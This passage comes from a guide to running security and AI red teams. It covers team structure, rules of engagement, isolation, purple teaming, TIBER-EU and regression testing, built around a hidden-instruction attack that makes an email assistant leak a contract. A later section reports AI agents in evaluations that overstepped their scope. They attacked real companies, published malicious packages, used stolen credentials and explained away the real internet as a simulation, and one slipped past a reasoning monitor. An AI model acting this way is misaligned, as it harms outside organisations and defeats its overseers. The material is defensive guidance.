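Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and theirs were short, with at most about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Applying the result to red teams requires a further extrapolation, because a team overlooking a flaw differs from a program giving a wrong answer. All 27 programmers also had the same task, whereas security and AI red teams look for partly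 different things. The experiment is therefore a closer match for two AI red teams than for a security red team and an AI red team.

It shows that putting people in different places and telling them not to talk is not enough to make their mistakes independent. A company that gives two teams different names and managers but the same training and instructions should expect them to miss many of the same problems.

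### What makes two teams miss different flaws

Skills probably matter most. Suppose the email assistant has 100 flaws. Forty are ordinary software flaws, 40 are flaws in how the model behaves, and 20 can be found only by combining both kinds of attack. Each team misses 10% of the flaws in its own field, 80% of those in the other's and 90% of the combined ones. The numbers are invented, and within each group the misses are unrelated:

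| Kind of flaw | Number | Security red team misses | AI red team misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 | 4 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Model | 40 | 32 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Combined | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 54 | 22.6 |

Each team does badly alone, but together they miss about 23 flaws, fewer than the 29 they would miss if their misses were unrelated. Their misses are negatively correlated because their skills differ. But about 16 of the 23 remaining flaws are combined ones, which separate teams are poorly equipped to find. If joint operations found ten of those, about 13 flaws would remain. The main argument for linked teams is that they keep the benefit of different skills and also search for attacks that need both.

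Shared tools can undo some of this benefit. If both teams use the same AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and the model wrongly marks a certain kind of leaked contract as harmless, neither team will report the leak, however different their skills are. One team could use a different judge, or a person could check a sample of the attacks marked as failures. Either option costs little compared with a second team.

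Teams that share information may also miss the same problems. Knight and Leveson's students all worked from one specification, and two red teams may start from the same diagram of the email assistant. If the diagram leaves out a connection to the company calendar, both teams may leave the calendar untested. One team should therefore make its own list of what the assistant can reach, even though this repeats some work.

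The teams have to share information before they can attack together, but if they meet at the start and agree on the likely weaknesses, they will probably look in the same places. It is better for each team to search alone first and write down what it found, including attacks that nearly worked. They can then compare notes and plan a joint attack. In the email assistant example, the hidden instruction that fails from outside the company is a near miss that the security red team needs to hear about.

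Giving the teams different managers probably helps least on its own, though it can matter when someone decides what is off limits. If a single manager runs both teams and bars them from testing an old mail server, both will miss every flaw on it. With two managers, one might question that decision.

None of this proves that two teams beat one merged team. Suppose the people in a merged team learn so much from each other that it misses only 15% of flaws. Two teams that each miss 30% would together miss fewer only if the correlation between their misses were below about 0.29. Popov and Strigini's *Reliability of Diverse Systems* describes a similar dispute among software engineers. Opponents of multiple versions say that better engineering of a single version brings similar benefits at lower cost, and supporters answer that nobody has proved this. They think such arguments can't be settled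 rationally until people agree on how to estimate the benefit in a given case. The same applies to red teams, since the sources here contain no measured miss rates for merged and separate ones.

### Whom the teams should report to

A red team's manager can influence which systems the team attacks and who hears about the results, so the choice of manager affects what the company learns.

A red team that reports to the head of a product has easy access to the engineers, knows what they will release next, and can get small flaws fixed within days. But the product head has promised a release date. If the team finds a serious flaw in the email assistant two weeks before launch, the product head will decide how serious it is and also have to explain any delay. This reporting line works well for engineers who test their own product, but poorly for a red team that is supposed to catch what they missed.

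The security chief has less to lose from a delay and already manages the people who watch the network, so for most companies it is sensible to put both teams under the security chief. One disadvantage is that the security chief is also responsible for the defences, so an undetected attack reflects badly on the department that has to report it. Another is that the security chief may see harm without a break-in, such as the policy Air Canada's chatbot invented, as someone else's responsibility.

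Sharing the results more widely reduces both risks. Google's AI red team has shared its results with detection and response staff, the teams that own the systems it attacked, and company leadership, according to Help Net Security. A manager who wanted to hide a finding would have to hide it from all of these groups.

A head of AI safety is more likely to take harm to users seriously and to understand why a model's failure can't simply be patched. But an AI red team that reports to one may lose touch with security operations and could wait weeks for permission to see server logs. It needs that permission in writing before an exercise or an incident.

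Internal audit and the board are furthest from the pressure to release, but they are badly suited to running a red team. A board may meet only a few times a year, while a flaw that sends contracts to strangers needs attention the same day. Auditors who directed the attacks would be less able to judge whether the red team was doing its job. Internal audit and the board are more useful as a second place to report problems. The board could regularly receive a list of unresolved serious findings, and the head of each red team could have the right to speak to the audit committee without asking a manager first.

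Written rights of this kind also remain in force when management changes. A red team whose influence depends on one sympathetic executive can lose it in a reorganisation. In July 2026, NDTV's *Top Microsoft Executives Replaced In Major AI Overhaul* described a report, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft's new head of security had replaced several senior executives. Microsoft declined to comment, and the article does not mention the company's red teams.

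If both teams report to the same person, that person can suppress both sets of findings. A company that wants each team to back up the other should give them different people to appeal to, even if they share a day-to-day manager.

### Small firms, product companies and AI laboratories

A small firm should normally hire a merged team from outside. It has too little work for one permanent red team, let alone two, and a contractor can send a security tester and an AI specialist together. A good security tester can also do more of the AI work than the firm might expect. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that many attacks on AI, including prompt injection, do not require an advanced degree, and that the most important asset is thinking like an attacker, which most red teams already do.

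A small firm can still get some of the benefit of a second team by changing testers every year or two. The new testers should look for flaws before they read the old report, then use it to check whether earlier flaws have come back. The firm loses some of the knowledge that returning testers would bring, so changing testers works best if the product is simple enough to learn in a few days.

Linked teams suit a large company that puts AI into many products. Fabian and Rosenblatt report that the vast majority of AI-related security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act or access sensitive information. Combined attacks matter most for these products, so the company could require a joint operation whenever a product gains access to private data or permission to act on its own, and let the teams work alone on the rest. A shared director, as Google had in 2023, makes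 joint work easier to schedule. Microsoft's separate organisations give each team more independence, but someone has to make sure joint operations still happen when both teams are busy.

An AI laboratory has a further reason to keep its teams separate, because they have more kinds of work to do. Fabian and Rosenblatt think that attackers rarely target a model by itself, except to steal its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy. A laboratory that keeps its weights secret therefore needs a security red team that tries to steal them. It also needs people to attack its products and people to measure whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. A virologist and a network intruder have few skills in common, so putting them in one team would save little.

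The laboratory still has to link these teams where their work overlaps. Before it lets a new AI agent write code on its own network, the two teams should test the agent together, because the people who measure capabilities know what the agent can do and the security red team knows which passwords and servers it could reach. The teams can report to different people, because a finding that a model is too dangerous to release has to reach whoever decides on the release, while a report of a stolen password has to reach security operations that day.

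## Authorising and running an exercise safely

When two red teams attack the email assistant together, they break into an account, send deceptive mail and move a document out of the company while other people are working. Most of this would be a crime without permission, and a careless team could leak real contracts. Suppose the company wants to know whether an attacker could reach the finance director's assistant from a junior employee's account. Most of the decisions that keep this exercise safe are made before the attack begins.

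### The attacker, the permission and the control group

The teams first decide whom they are imitating. Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that Google's AI red team separates practical attacks from theoretical ones by reading recent research and checking where the company uses AI. For the email assistant, the attacker could be a criminal group that wants to read a contract before a takeover, or an employee who already has an account. A red team imitating the criminals has to get in first, which tests the company's defences against false login pages but may use up half the time. If the company already knows how often its staff fall for such pages, it can give the red team a junior employee's password to start with.

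The goal of an exercise should be an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a particular contract reaching an address outside the company. A team asked to "see whether the assistant is secure" tends to hand in a list of odd things the assistant wrote, which doesn't show whether an attacker would have got the contract.

The teams then need a letter of authority that lists the systems, dates and testers, signed by someone with power over those systems. That person can be hard to find, because the company controls so little of the email assistant. The rented model may run on its developer's machines and the mail may sit with a cloud provider, and the company's chief executive can't authorise an attack on either. The company has to check what each supplier's terms allow and ask in writing for anything more, or leave the supplier's systems out. Otherwise, a supplier may mistake the exercise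 for a real attack and suspend the company's account halfway through. Every tester should be able to produce the letter, which should include a phone number that someone answers at night.

The control group is the few people who know about the exercise in advance and can halt it. Four might be enough here: a senior security manager, the person who runs the assistant, a lawyer, and somebody who would hear if the operations centre decided to shut down the mail system or call the police. The analysts on shift should not know. If they catch the attack suspiciously fast, or someone mentions "the test" in a chat, too many people knew. The group was too small or had the wrong members if the analysts disconnect the mail server overnight and nobody who could have stopped them is awake.

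### Rules of engagement

Google published an outline of its own rules in March 2026. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, its red teams have few constraints on what they may target, but strict ones on how they go about it:

- They may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages.
- They may not coerce, bribe or threaten anyone.
- They never have access to real customer data. If they find a flaw that might expose some, they take steps to make sure that nobody touches it.
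- They keep a detailed log of everything they do, partly so that defenders can tell their actions from a real attack.

A company that rents its model would have little left to attack if it copied the first rule word for word. A workable version is "only systems that we own, or whose owner has agreed in writing". The company also has to enforce the rule on customer data through account permissions, because the testers' restraint won't be enough. A human tester can leave a folder of customer files closed, but an AI assistant told to find the latest contract may open 50 files on the way.

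A standard penetration test agreement is a good starting point for the rest. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, a duty to report any production data the tester encounters, and terms for keeping and destroying evidence. For the email assistant, the company should also specify which accounts may receive a hidden instruction, where the assistant may send the stolen contract, and whether the testers may alter the assistant's memory.

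Rules are too vague if the testers keep phoning the control group to ask what they mean. They can also be too tight. A ban on internal mail would stop the testers from reaching the finance director's assistant, and the exercise would end without testing the one thing the company wanted to test.

### Synthetic accounts and network isolation

Google creates synthetic accounts that its red teams may attack. The company would need two such accounts, one for a junior employee and one for a finance director. It would fill the director's mailbox with invented contracts, each containing a unique phrase that is easy to search for later.

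For this exercise, these fake accounts belong in the live system, with their access to real shared files removed. They couldn't harm anyone in a separate copy of the system, but the operations centre doesn't watch the copy, so its analysts would have nothing to detect. In the live system the analysts can see the accounts, but the fake director's assistant may be able to open the same shared folders as a real director's. Before the attack, somebody should ask the assistant for the latest contract. If it returns a real one, the accounts aren't ready. The accounts also need past logins and ordinary mail, or an analyst will recognise them as fake at once.

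Invented names need checking too. The web address of a made-up supplier in a fake contract may already belong to someone, or someone may register it later. The company should use only web addresses it has registered itself.

A live system has to stay connected to the network, so isolation means using an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else blocked. The attack only counts if the stolen contract leaves the company, so the list for the two synthetic accounts should contain one outside address, on a server that the red team controls. One named person then tries to send something to an address that isn't on the list and records what happened. If nobody can say who ran this test and when, the isolation described in the plan hasn't been checked.

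### Running the attack and cleaning up

Dividing the work is fairly easy, because the security red team takes over the account and the AI red team writes the hidden instruction. The teams also have to agree on one log and one lead who can halt both of them. If the log contains an action that neither team recognises, the lead can't rule out a real intruder and has to stop the exercise until someone explains it.

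The AI red team should do most of its work beforehand, on a closed copy of the assistant. An instruction that works once in 100 tries might take hundreds of emails on the live system, and the analysts would probably notice those first. A real attacker may not have a copy to practise on, so the final report should include how many tries the team needed on theirs.

The teams also agree on events that stop the exercise without any discussion:

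- a real contract or customer record appears in anything that the testers receive
- the assistant sends mail to an account that is not on the list, or changes one
- the operations centre is about to cut off a service that staff need
- someone finds signs of a real intruder
- nobody in the control group answers the phone

If the testers have to debate whether a file counts as real, the stop condition was too vague. They should also test the stop procedure before they start, by phoning the number, revoking the synthetic accounts' access and timing how long the assistant takes to stop.

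The attack may then take only an afternoon. The security red team logs in as the junior employee, and the lead calls the control group before anyone sends the email, because this is the last point at which they can stop without consequences. Everyone then waits to see whether the contract arrives and whether an analyst reacts. If the email fails, the testers may try another wording within the rules, but they may not pick a new target. If the log contains many actions that were not in the plan, the plan was probably poor or the team stopped following it.

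Deleting accounts is not enough to clean up after an attack on an AI assistant, because the hidden instruction may survive in a mailbox, in the assistant's memory, or in a summary it wrote. The teams work through the log and remove each item, and then someone who took no part in the exercise searches for the unique phrases from the invented contracts. The clean-up has failed if one of those phrases turns up in a real employee's search results a month later, or if a password from the exercise still works.

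### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, several organisations disclosed tests in which precautions like these had failed or were missing. The tests were capability evaluations, not red team exercises, so the targets were usually invented and no security staff were defending them. In a capability evaluation, the model is the attacker. Testers may run it thousands of times, and they often switch off its safeguards to see its full ability.

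Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had broken into three organisations while playing capture the flag, a game in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environment. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines were online without either company knowing, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two.

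In one of the games, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't get what it needed from the invented target and attacked the real company instead. In another game, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. One of them leaked credentials, which the model then used. An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an outside company's systems, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

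Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations and started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

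The earliest of these cases dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar objected that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. A fourth incident, from January, supports the objection. The first search missed it, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

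Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. After a longer investigation, it wrote that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, and that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Its July description of the Opus 4.7 attack mentions that the model extracted data, and the later one adds that it deleted a user's account. A company that has to disclose an incident within days should expect to make similar corrections, and should say so in the disclosure, as Anthropic did.

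Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by 31 August the company had built software that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. The company had also asked outside testers to keep evaluations offline by default and to check that each one is offline before it begins.

**Meta.** On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta said it was investigating. *Meta AI breaches external firm during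 security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's statement as very brief and vague. The published parts of the statement don't explain how anyone noticed the break-in or what Meta changed.

**Google's Gemini model** hacked three companies in May, during another test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed this in the autumn, according to a news report quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog (2026). The TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at a security company, puts the delay at roughly four months. Irregular was presumably responsible for isolation here too, but few details are public about what failed, how Google noticed and what it changed.

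Irregular replied in mid-August, before Google's confirmation, with *Addressing Recent Incidents*. *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company's engineers normally check that a fictional company name doesn't belong to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known real address. It says nobody spotted the attacks because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, and because ordinary monitoring tools are little help when they flag nearly everything a model does in a hacking test. Irregular disabled the evaluation, expanded its manual checks and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Semafor reports that it has also cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

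The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reported complaints that Irregular's reply contained nothing new and gave no total number of incidents. The critics have a point, because Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. The two accounts may be compatible if one network setting caused all three incidents, but a customer can't tell from them which of its own tests went wrong. The SC Media column suggests asking a testing firm, before signing, whether it could tell you months later if your runs had used a faulty configuration.

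Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, while Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it were responsible. Anthropic's approach is more useful to anyone who hires a testing firm, because although Irregular built the environment, Anthropic wrote the prompt and could have watched the runs as they happened.

**The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)**, a government body, was responsible for isolating its own test runs and had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI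 has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, notes that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution.

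AISI noticed on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its security staff got an alert about data leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped every run within an hour. AISI was far quicker than Anthropic, but this was partly luck, because the alert came from general security monitoring and nobody was watching the test itself. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests in the meantime and could now resume most of its work.

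These cases do not establish a general failure rate. The two actions by OpenAI's model came from a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's, about one in five of its 43. Irregular's figure is below one in 10,000. The tasks and settings differed, and the AISI runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used.

### When the attacker is an AI agent

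Some of these lessons, such as checking invented names and testing the isolation, carry over to any red team. Others apply only if the red team uses an AI agent for its attacks. Cutting off the internet completely doesn't carry over well, because an exercise on a live mail system has to let at least one message out.

An agent may not realise that it has gone outside the exercise's scope, or may realise and carry on anyway. A human tester who was looking for the company's mail server and found a stranger's website would normally stop. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that they were real, but about as likely as before to go ahead. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

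Reminding a model which systems are in scope helps, but the effect fades within a few steps. When Anthropic inserted such a reminder, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 55% after one intervening step and 40% after three. A rule at the top of the prompt could be hundreds of steps old by the time it matters, so the allowlist has to be the main safeguard.

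Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An agent may reason from a false claim, as Mythos 5 did when it repeatedly explained away the real internet as a simulation.

An agent also needs a way to end its task. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run with a permitted way to quit, and the model always quit within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. Before an agent attacks the email assistant, someone should therefore confirm that the contract is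 in the mailbox, that the accounts won't expire during the run, and that the agent can end the task itself.

The people in charge have to be available for longer, too. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone with the power to stop the agent has to stay on duty throughout the run, or the agent has to stop when that person goes off duty.

Software can help people monitor the agent, but it should check where the agent's traffic goes and not rely on the agent's explanations. In an Anthropic test, a monitor that reviews models' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

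The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since issued voluntary advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies suggest placing canaries (decoys that reveal when an agent has left its boundary) and want operators to use AI systems for red teaming only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

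Most companies would count their live mail system as critical. To test the email assistant cautiously, a company can let an agent develop and rehearse the hidden instruction on the closed copy, then have a person send it in the live system. This makes the exercise somewhat less realistic. Fabian and Rosenblatt warn that attackers who use AI move at machine speed and may have taken the data before an alert reaches the operations centre. A company that wants to know whether its analysts can keep up will eventually have to run an agent against live systems, and it should start with accounts that hold only invented data and have no access to anything else.

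## Working with the defenders

An attack on the email assistant also tests the analysts who watch the network. What the company learns about them depends on how much the analysts know about the attack. They may know nothing, know only that an attack is coming, or sit beside the red team and follow every step.

### Unannounced attacks, announced attacks and purple teaming

Only the control group and the red team know about an unannounced attack in advance. No other kind of exercise shows whether analysts would notice an attack on an ordinary day, with other alerts waiting. But it does little to explain a failure. If nobody reacts when the contract leaves the company, the assistant may have kept no record of the files it opened, or nobody may have read the record. An unannounced attack also tests only one shift on one day, so analysts who would catch this attack half the time are as likely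 to pass as to fail.

In an announced attack, the defenders know the period in which the red team will strike, and perhaps its goal, but the two sides still compete. This measures the best the defenders can do. It is a fair test of tools and procedures, such as whether an analyst who suspects the assistant knows how to switch it off, but it can't show whether anyone would have become suspicious without the warning.

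In purple teaming, the red team sends the hidden instruction, stops, and asks the analysts what they can see. If they see nothing, both teams look for the missing record and try again ten minutes later. The company gets a lot of detail for each hour of work, but learns almost nothing about the analysts' speed or judgement, because they already know which alert matters.

| Exercise | What the defenders know | What it measures | What it hides |
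|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced attack | Nothing | Detection and response on a normal day | Why the defenders missed a step |
| Announced attack | An attack is coming, and perhaps its target | The defenders' best performance | Whether they would have noticed without a warning |
| Purple teaming | Each step as it happens | Whether each step leaves a trace or raises an alert | Speed, and judgement under uncertainty |

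Running the same attack both with and without warning the analysts helps locate the problem. If they catch it only when they expect it, they have the right tools and probably lack time or attention. If they miss it both times, hiring more analysts may not help, since the assistant may not be producing the records they need.

A company that has just installed an email assistant should probably start with purple teaming, because nobody has yet written alerts for the assistant. An unannounced attack would take a lot of work just to show that the alerts are missing. Once the alerts exist, an unannounced attack can test whether people respond to them.

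### The European rules for banks

The most formal model runs in the opposite order, with a long secret attack first and cooperation afterwards. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, a simulated attack on live systems based on research into the firm's likely attackers. The *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) from the European Central Bank (ECB) calls for a test at least every three years at the large banks the ECB oversees, though the ECB can change the interval. The rules cover the computer systems behind a bank's critical functions, which can include an AI system if one of those functions depends on it.

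Only DORA and the Commission's regulation are legally binding. TIBER-EU, a framework the ECB first published in 2018, explains how to carry out the tests. The current version is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). Older descriptions can mislead, because the ECB announced in February 2025 that purple teaming had become mandatory and that the "white team" was now the "control team". The ECB's *Publication of TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022) introduced the first guidance on purple teaming, at participants' request, after more than 75 tests.

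The European Commission limits knowledge of a test to the control team, the bank's management body, the testers, the researchers who study likely attackers, and the authority that oversees the test. These people refer to the test by a code name where possible. The ECB wants at least one member of the control team to be able to find out if anyone detects the test.

The timetable is long:

| Stage | Time |
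|---|---|
| Research into likely attackers | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack plan | 2 to 3 weeks, as a guide |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Red team's report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Blue team's report, replay and purple teaming | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Summary and repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's confirmation that both reports are complete |

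During the attack, the red team works through at least three scenarios and reports to the control team every week. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network. This way, a bank that keeps the testers out for two months can still learn what would have happened if they had got in. The red team's report has to list every leg-up so that readers don't mistake access it was given for access it gained itself.

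After the attack, the head of the control team tells the blue team that a test took place. The red team reports which routes worked and which failed. The blue team then goes through the same steps and lists what it detected, with the log entries that prove it. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the blue team also records where it disagrees with the red team's account.

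The two teams then replay the attack together, using the timeline in their reports. They discuss how each step worked, what might have stopped it, and what the red team could have done with more time. In the purple teaming that follows, they work on questions the attack left open and may try, on live systems, steps that the red team never reached.

The defenders may find it hard to switch from fighting the red team to helping it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) asks the red team to lead by example, explaining its tactics and acknowledging what the defenders did well. Nobody passes or fails a TIBER-EU test, which probably also helps, because analysts whose jobs depended on the result would have good reason to dispute every step.

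If the defenders discover the test early, the control team can pause it or use a cover story, such as a routine penetration test. The ECB warns that testers often pause and then return with the same method that gave them away. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the attack can continue with the defenders' knowledge. In "catch-and-release", the defenders report what they have found, the red team confirms whether it was responsible, and the defenders let it back in, for example by unlocking an account. In a "war game", the defenders also know which targets the red team is trying to reach. The ECB classes both as purple teaming, but a war game is close to an announced attack.

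Much of this would suit a company with an email assistant, but the timetable would be too slow. If the blue team and the bank each use all the time allowed, the repair plan arrives at least 18 weeks after the attack ends. An assistant updated every two weeks would have had nine updates by then. The ECB does let a bank start repairing a critical flaw during the test. It also describes the tests as snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments. A company outside these rules could keep the same sequence but shorten it, perhaps to a two-week attack with a replay the following week.

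### The activity log

A replay depends on an accurate record of what the red team did. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google's red teams must keep an activity log to provide an audit trail, let defenders tell the exercise from a real attack, and show afterwards what the defenders missed.

The audit log protects the testers as well as the company. If a real contract goes missing during the week of the exercise, the log can show which files the testers opened. This evidence is much less convincing if the testers could have edited the log, so they should write it to a store that lets them add entries but not change existing ones.

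The testers need to log their actions as they go, not each evening, so that the control group can quickly tell an exercise from a real attack. Suppose an analyst reports a strange login to the junior employee's account at 14:10. A member of the control group looks for a log entry with the same account, network address and time. If there is one, the analyst can carry on without being told that it's an exercise. If there isn't, the control group has to assume that the intruder is real.

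The analysts themselves shouldn't be able to check the log during an unannounced attack. They would soon learn to ask the red team whether it was responsible and wait for an answer, which is dangerous if the intruder is real. The ECB accepts that if a real attack happens during a test, the bank may have to reveal the test to its defenders so they can tell the two apart.

For an AI system, the log should include the exact text of each hidden instruction, the version of the assistant, every file the assistant opened and every message it sent, as well as times and addresses. It should also include failed attempts, because without them nobody can tell later whether an instruction worked every time or once in 50 tries.

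After the exercise, the teams compare the log with what the defenders saw. The ECB's purple teaming guidance lists five kinds of red team activity that are worth walking through again. The examples and repairs below apply them to the email assistant:

| What happened | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The step left no trace in the defenders' logs | The assistant opened a contract, but nothing recorded it | Record which files the assistant opens |
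| The logs showed it, but nobody detected it | The assistant opened 50 contracts in a minute | Write an alert for this pattern |
| An alert appeared, but analysts mishandled it | An analyst took it for the director's normal work | Show analysts the email that the assistant had just read |
| The defenders' response didn't work | An analyst reset the director's password, but the assistant stayed logged in | Change the procedure and test it |
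| The response closed the route too late | An analyst blocked the outside address after the contract had gone | Respond faster, or automatically |

A company that records only "detected" or "not detected" would count the last three as successes, although the contract was stolen each time.

### From a finding to a regression test

Suppose the exercise produces this finding: a hidden instruction in internal mail can make a director's assistant send a contract outside the company. The European Commission requires a bank's repair plan to cover several points for each finding, and they would suit any company:

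- what is wrong, and its root cause
- what the bank will do about it, how urgent that is and when it should be finished
- which staff or departments are responsible
- the risk of not doing it

The finding needs one owner. The weakness involves the model, the mail system and the file permissions. These may belong to three different teams, each of which could reasonably say that the problem lies with the other two. The best owner is usually the person who runs the assistant, provided they can get all three teams to make changes.

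How useful a repair is depends on what the company identifies as the root cause. If it concludes that the problem was a filter missing a suspicious phrase, it will add the phrase to a list. If it concludes that the problem was the assistant's ability to send any file to anyone without asking, it will limit what the assistant can send, which also stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The owner should then check whether other products have the same weakness. Google's red team told Help Net Security that the company applies the lessons of an exercise to every product that can benefit.

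Suppose the company changes the assistant so that it needs approval before it sends an attachment outside. The red team, rather than the engineers who made the change, should then repeat the attack. If the attack used to work on 30% of tries and the repair did nothing, ten tries would all fail only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10). Ten failures are fairly good evidence that the repair helped, but poor evidence that the attack no longer works, because an attack with a 5% success rate would also fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. The testers should also vary the attack, in case the repair works only against the email in their report.

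The last step is a regression test, which checks each new version of a product for old flaws that have returned. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the company's tool for this, RAMPART, allows more continuous coverage as systems change. The case for such a tool is strong when a product has 26 updates a year, because no red team will come back 26 times to try the same email. But the announcement gives no figure for how many returning flaws RAMPART has caught.

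Whatever tool the company uses, one try per update isn't enough. If it makes 50 tries per update and the flaw returns with a 5% success rate, the test has a 92% chance of catching it on the first update. At a 1% success rate, the chance is only 39%, though it rises to about 95% by the sixth update. The test should check whether an invented contract reached a test address, because the assistant may write a polite refusal and send the file anyway.

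The company should test the alert as well. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande on Google's methods, describes how red team findings lead both to automatic tests for the flaw and to new ways of detecting attacks. Detection can fail without anyone noticing. If an update renames a field in the assistant's log, an alert that depends on that field may never fire again, and the analysts could assume there are no attacks. A regression test that also checks for the alert would expose the fault at the next update.

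### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Some attacks will still work when the red team retests them, because developers can reduce prompt injection but not eliminate it. One option is to withhold the feature. Daniel Fabian told Help Net Security that Google doesn't launch a feature if it can't do so safely, and that ordinary measures such as restricting access and checking input and output can often reduce the risk significantly. The email assistant is already in use, but the company can still remove one of its permissions.

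Grzelak and colleagues recommend surrounding an unpredictable model with predictable software. Filters can check what enters and leaves the model, and engineers can test the filters separately. An agent can have access to only a short list of tools, and only in specific situations. Grzelak and colleagues also suggest using a second AI model to judge the first one's answers, but warn that an attacker may pass hostile text through the first model to the second.

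Repeated attempts are more likely to get past a judge than a fixed limit. Suppose a hidden instruction works on 2% of tries and a second model catches 90% of those successes, so 0.2% of tries succeed. If each try is independent, a criminal who sends 500 emails still has a 63% chance of getting at least one contract. A rule that lets the assistant send attachments only to approved addresses would stop all 500, unless the criminal controls an approved address or can get around the rule.

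Monitoring should cover what the limits still allow. The company could add an alert for when the email assistant suddenly searches through contracts just after reading a message, or tries to write to an unfamiliar address.

The company then records the risk that remains. A useful entry might read: "The hidden instruction still works about once in 50 tries. It can reach only the director's own contracts, and attachments can go only to approved addresses. The finance director accepts this risk until 1 March. We will review it sooner if the assistant gains a new permission." Someone who would have to answer for the loss should accept the risk, and the red team shouldn't sign on that person's behalf. The entry should have an end date, because without one nobody has a reason to look at it again.

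### Google's case for an attacking agent

An alert is useful only if someone or something acts on it in time. In August, Fabian (2026) argued in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that AI agents can now move so quickly after breaking in that they often reach their goals before an analyst can review the alert. He expects ransomware groups and criminals who sell access to hacked networks to adopt agents first, because they care most about volume and can tolerate some mistakes. Attackers with a carefully chosen target will be slower to trust an unpredictable agent with access that took them months to get.

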